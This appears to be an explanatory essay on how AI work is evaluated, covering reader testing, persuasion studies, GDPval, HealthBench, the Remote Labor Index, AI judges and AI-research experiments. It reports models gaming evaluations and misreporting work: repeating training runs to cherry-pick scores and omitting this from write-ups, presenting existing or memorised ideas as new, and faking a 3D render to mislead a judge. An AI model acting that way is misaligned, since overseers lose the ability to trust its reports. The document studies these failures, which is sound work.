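Some texts are meant to have an effect on readers that can be measured. A leaflet about tenants' rights, for example, should teach tenants their rights. To compare two versions, an evaluator can run an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of tenants and asking both groups the same questions. Suppose 200 people read each version, and on average they answer 68% of the questions correctly after the first and 60% after the second. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points around the average, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, so the first version almost certainly teaches more of what the questions cover.

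Testing a leaflet by asking its readers questions doesn't require a reference leaflet or a judgment about which leaflet is better written. But somebody still has to write the questions. If they cover deposits but not evictions, a leaflet that leaves out evictions will still do well. A writer who has seen the questions could also just print the answers, much as a coding agent can write code to suit visible tests. The results also depend on when readers are tested, because they may forget within a week what they knew five minutes after reading.

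The method also requires most readers to share a purpose. Tenants generally want to know their rights, but a class reading the essay about banning cars has no shared aim. And a student's essay is usually meant to develop the student's own thinking, which testing its readers can't measure.

### Persuasion as the wrong standard

An argumentative essay has an obvious measurable purpose, which is to change readers' minds. An evaluator can ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read the essay, and compare the change with that in a group that read something unrelated. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in a similar way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, though through conversation rather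 than essays.

The researchers found that further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a different prompt up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting the model to fill its messages with information. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompts that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

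This doesn't prove that false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that makes more claims may run out of solid facts and add weaker ones. But an evaluator who measured only the change in opinion would have judged the less accurate models better. Those models would be functionally correct if the user's task was to win people over by any means, though few teachers or readers would call the result good argument.

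The evaluator could reject any text that contains a false claim and rank the rest by how much they change readers' opinions. This would require checking every claim, and a text that alarms readers with carefully selected true facts would still rank above one that presents both sides fairly and leaves readers undecided.

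## Professional work graded by experts and rubrics

A legal memo usually has a clearer purpose than an essay, because it should tell a client where they stand. A care plan should help a patient recover, and a builder should be able to work from a window design. But no program can test whether such work succeeds. The memo's advice may not matter until a court case years later, and nobody should try a doubtful care plan on a patient just to grade it. Evaluators therefore rely on experts in the field, who can compare two pieces of work, list in advance what a good one should contain, or decide whether a client would accept it.

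### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to grade work from 44 occupations, including jobs in law, nursing and real estate, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task, they supplied a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable, such as a report or a set of slides. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks an average of five times to check that it was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could do it with the information given.

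Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks by ranking unlabelled deliverables from models and from professionals in the experts' own occupation. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok's deliverables occasionally included the name "Grok".

In 2025, the best of seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with a professional's. All seven models are now several generations old. The result of a comparison doesn't prove whether a deliverable is good enough to use. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, roughly half usable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% better than the professional's.

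To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71% between experts, and 66% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

The gap between those figures is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50% agreement, since its score could never be more than 0.5 away from an expert's. Experts are 21 points above that level and the automated grader is 16. The automated grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which could be another case of AI judges favouring their own output. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

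The lack of a quick check also makes the models less useful at work. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional 39% of the time. If the expert reviews its work and redoes the task whenever GPT-5 has not won, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If a test could grade the deliverable in a second, the total would fall to about 251 minutes, or 1.6 times as fast.

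### HealthBench

For HealthBench (2025), doctors wrote the grading criteria before seeing any system's answers, and a language model applies the criteria. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which has 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own rubric, which adds points for good features of an answer and subtracts points for harmful ones.

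Suppose a parent writes late at night that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A baby that young needs urgent medical care. A doctor might write the four criteria below, which a model then applies to two replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +5 | No | Yes |
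| Explains why a fever is serious at this age | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby this young | −8 | Yes | No |

Reply A earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points and reply B earns 5 + 3 = 8. A perfect reply would earn 18, so A scores 28% and B scores 44%. Yet B is arguably more dangerous, because a parent who follows it may wait until morning, while a parent who follows A will take the baby to a hospital, where the staff can deal with a dose of ibuprofen.

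If the doctor had subtracted four points for ibuprofen instead of eight, A would have scored 50% and come out ahead. The ranking therefore depends on numbers that another doctor could reasonably have set differently. One solution is to make urgent care a condition of getting any points, like a blocker in FrontierCode.

A high average can also hide dangerous replies. According to the survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for information they needed.

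### What a list of criteria gains and loses

A rubric makes expert judgement much easier to reuse. Once the doctors have written the criteria, a model can grade replies from any number of systems, whereas each new comparison in GDPval takes an expert more than an hour. Graders are also more likely to agree on whether a reply recommends ibuprofen than on whether it is a good reply, and developers can see which criteria a system fails.

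However, a rubric doesn't measure anything its author left out. A reply could meet all three positive criteria in the example but put the advice to go to hospital after a thousand words about thermometers. It would score 100%, although a frightened parent might stop reading before reaching that advice.

Training a model on such scores can make this worse. Mentioning one more warning sign may earn points, and it loses none unless the rubric penalises length or irrelevance, so the model could learn to list every warning sign it knows in every reply. An expert who read the whole reply would notice the clutter, but somebody has to anticipate it to add a criterion against it, just as a maintainer has to anticipate future changes to code.

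### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried using a separate rubric for each project in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the items in a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they had evaluators judge the work as a whole.

HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quotes one of the developers, Udari Sehwag, on a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions. No client would pay for it, but a weighted rubric might still give it most of the points for its style, materials and presentation.

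Most of the 240 projects are past work that Mazeika and colleagues bought from freelancers. The projects cover animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, among other fields, and each comes with the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. Three evaluators judge whether an AI agent's deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The majority verdict decides whether the project passes, and the agent's automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

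The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more often than the GDPval experts. But almost all the deliverables failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the evaluators would agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

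### Why the first scores were so low

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Shortly before, GDPval had reported that the best model was close to parity with professionals.

Project length doesn't seem to explain the difference in results, although the freelance projects took professionals an average of 29 hours, compared with about seven for the GDPval tasks. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the freelance benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, one of its developers, reports that longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. Agents could write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music.

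The type of work probably matters more. GDPval focuses on office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects involve video, 3D models or technical drawings. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple code. Of all the deliverables, 46% were poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

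Scores have risen since. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported automation rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The rise from 2.5% reflects better software as well as better models. The new agents could use more than 30 professional applications, work for up to 24 hours and revise their deliverables after criticism from a second agent.

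### An AI judge that stopped working

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold to match the human results for four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
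| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated the new models by a factor of two to three. Even if it accepted every good deliverable from GPT-5.5, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. It can't have accepted more than about 3% of the earlier models' bad deliverables.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a deliverable can mislead such a judge. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. To notice this, the judge would have had to inspect the model in 3D software, which AI systems are still weak at using. Older AI models were less able to produce convincing fakes, so the judge's low error rate on their work was a poor guide to its accuracy on newer work.

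The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did. A developer could use it to see whether a new version of a model is better than the last, but not to find out how many projects a client would accept.

### AI research judged by a score

AI research is professional work that evaluators can sometimes grade with a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

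The score is the share of the human method's gain that the model's method recovers:

share recovered = (model's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline).

Sol's method recovered 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, after Epoch AI excluded improvements outside the task's scope and accounted for how much the method slowed training. For example, if the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a method that recovered 15% of the gain would score 51.5. A more generous calculation put Sol's share at 35%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

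Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If results vary randomly by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a method that does nothing will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. In the example above, the method would seem to recover 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new.

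### AI research judged by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human judgement instead in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

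The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers for anonymous peer review, but the results are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only those accepted. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were better placed than anonymous reviewers to judge the answers.

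The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. For one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that differs from what it was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments bizarre and thought the agent had chosen its examples by hand. Both found the writing hard to follow, but they were impressed that the agents had run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble.

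AI reviewers had given the agents similar criticism during the project, but their reviews listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. This resembles the weighting problem in HealthBench, because the list of faults was of limited use to agents that couldn't tell which ones were fatal.

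### What each study could detect

Epoch AI's score can detect a small improvement and compare it with a human achievement, while a review score of 1 or 2 doesn't show how close an agent came. Epoch AI's score would also give full credit to a strange method that works, whereas a researcher who has already answered the question may prefer their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and two papers are too few to show how often agents fail.

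The reviewers could detect a badly chosen experiment, a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence, or a contribution that was already known, none of which would show up in Epoch AI's score. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score in the experiment by partly rebuilding SDPO, and didn't mention where the idea came from. Epoch AI's researchers discovered this, and the repeated runs, only by examining what the models had done.

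The kind of evaluation may also affect how honestly a model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result when the researchers repeated one of the projects with it, but the same model had inflated its score in Epoch AI's experiment. A target number may have encouraged the inflation, but the tasks and the agent software also differed, and the comparison rests on only one run of each.

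An evaluation can combine automated checks with rubric grading. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research. A program compares the agent's results with reference values, and an AI reviewer grades the research against a rubric. The reviewer reads the agent's paper, its code and the record of its actions, because the paper alone may not reveal invented results or reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews every run, so the researchers compared its grades with an expert's.
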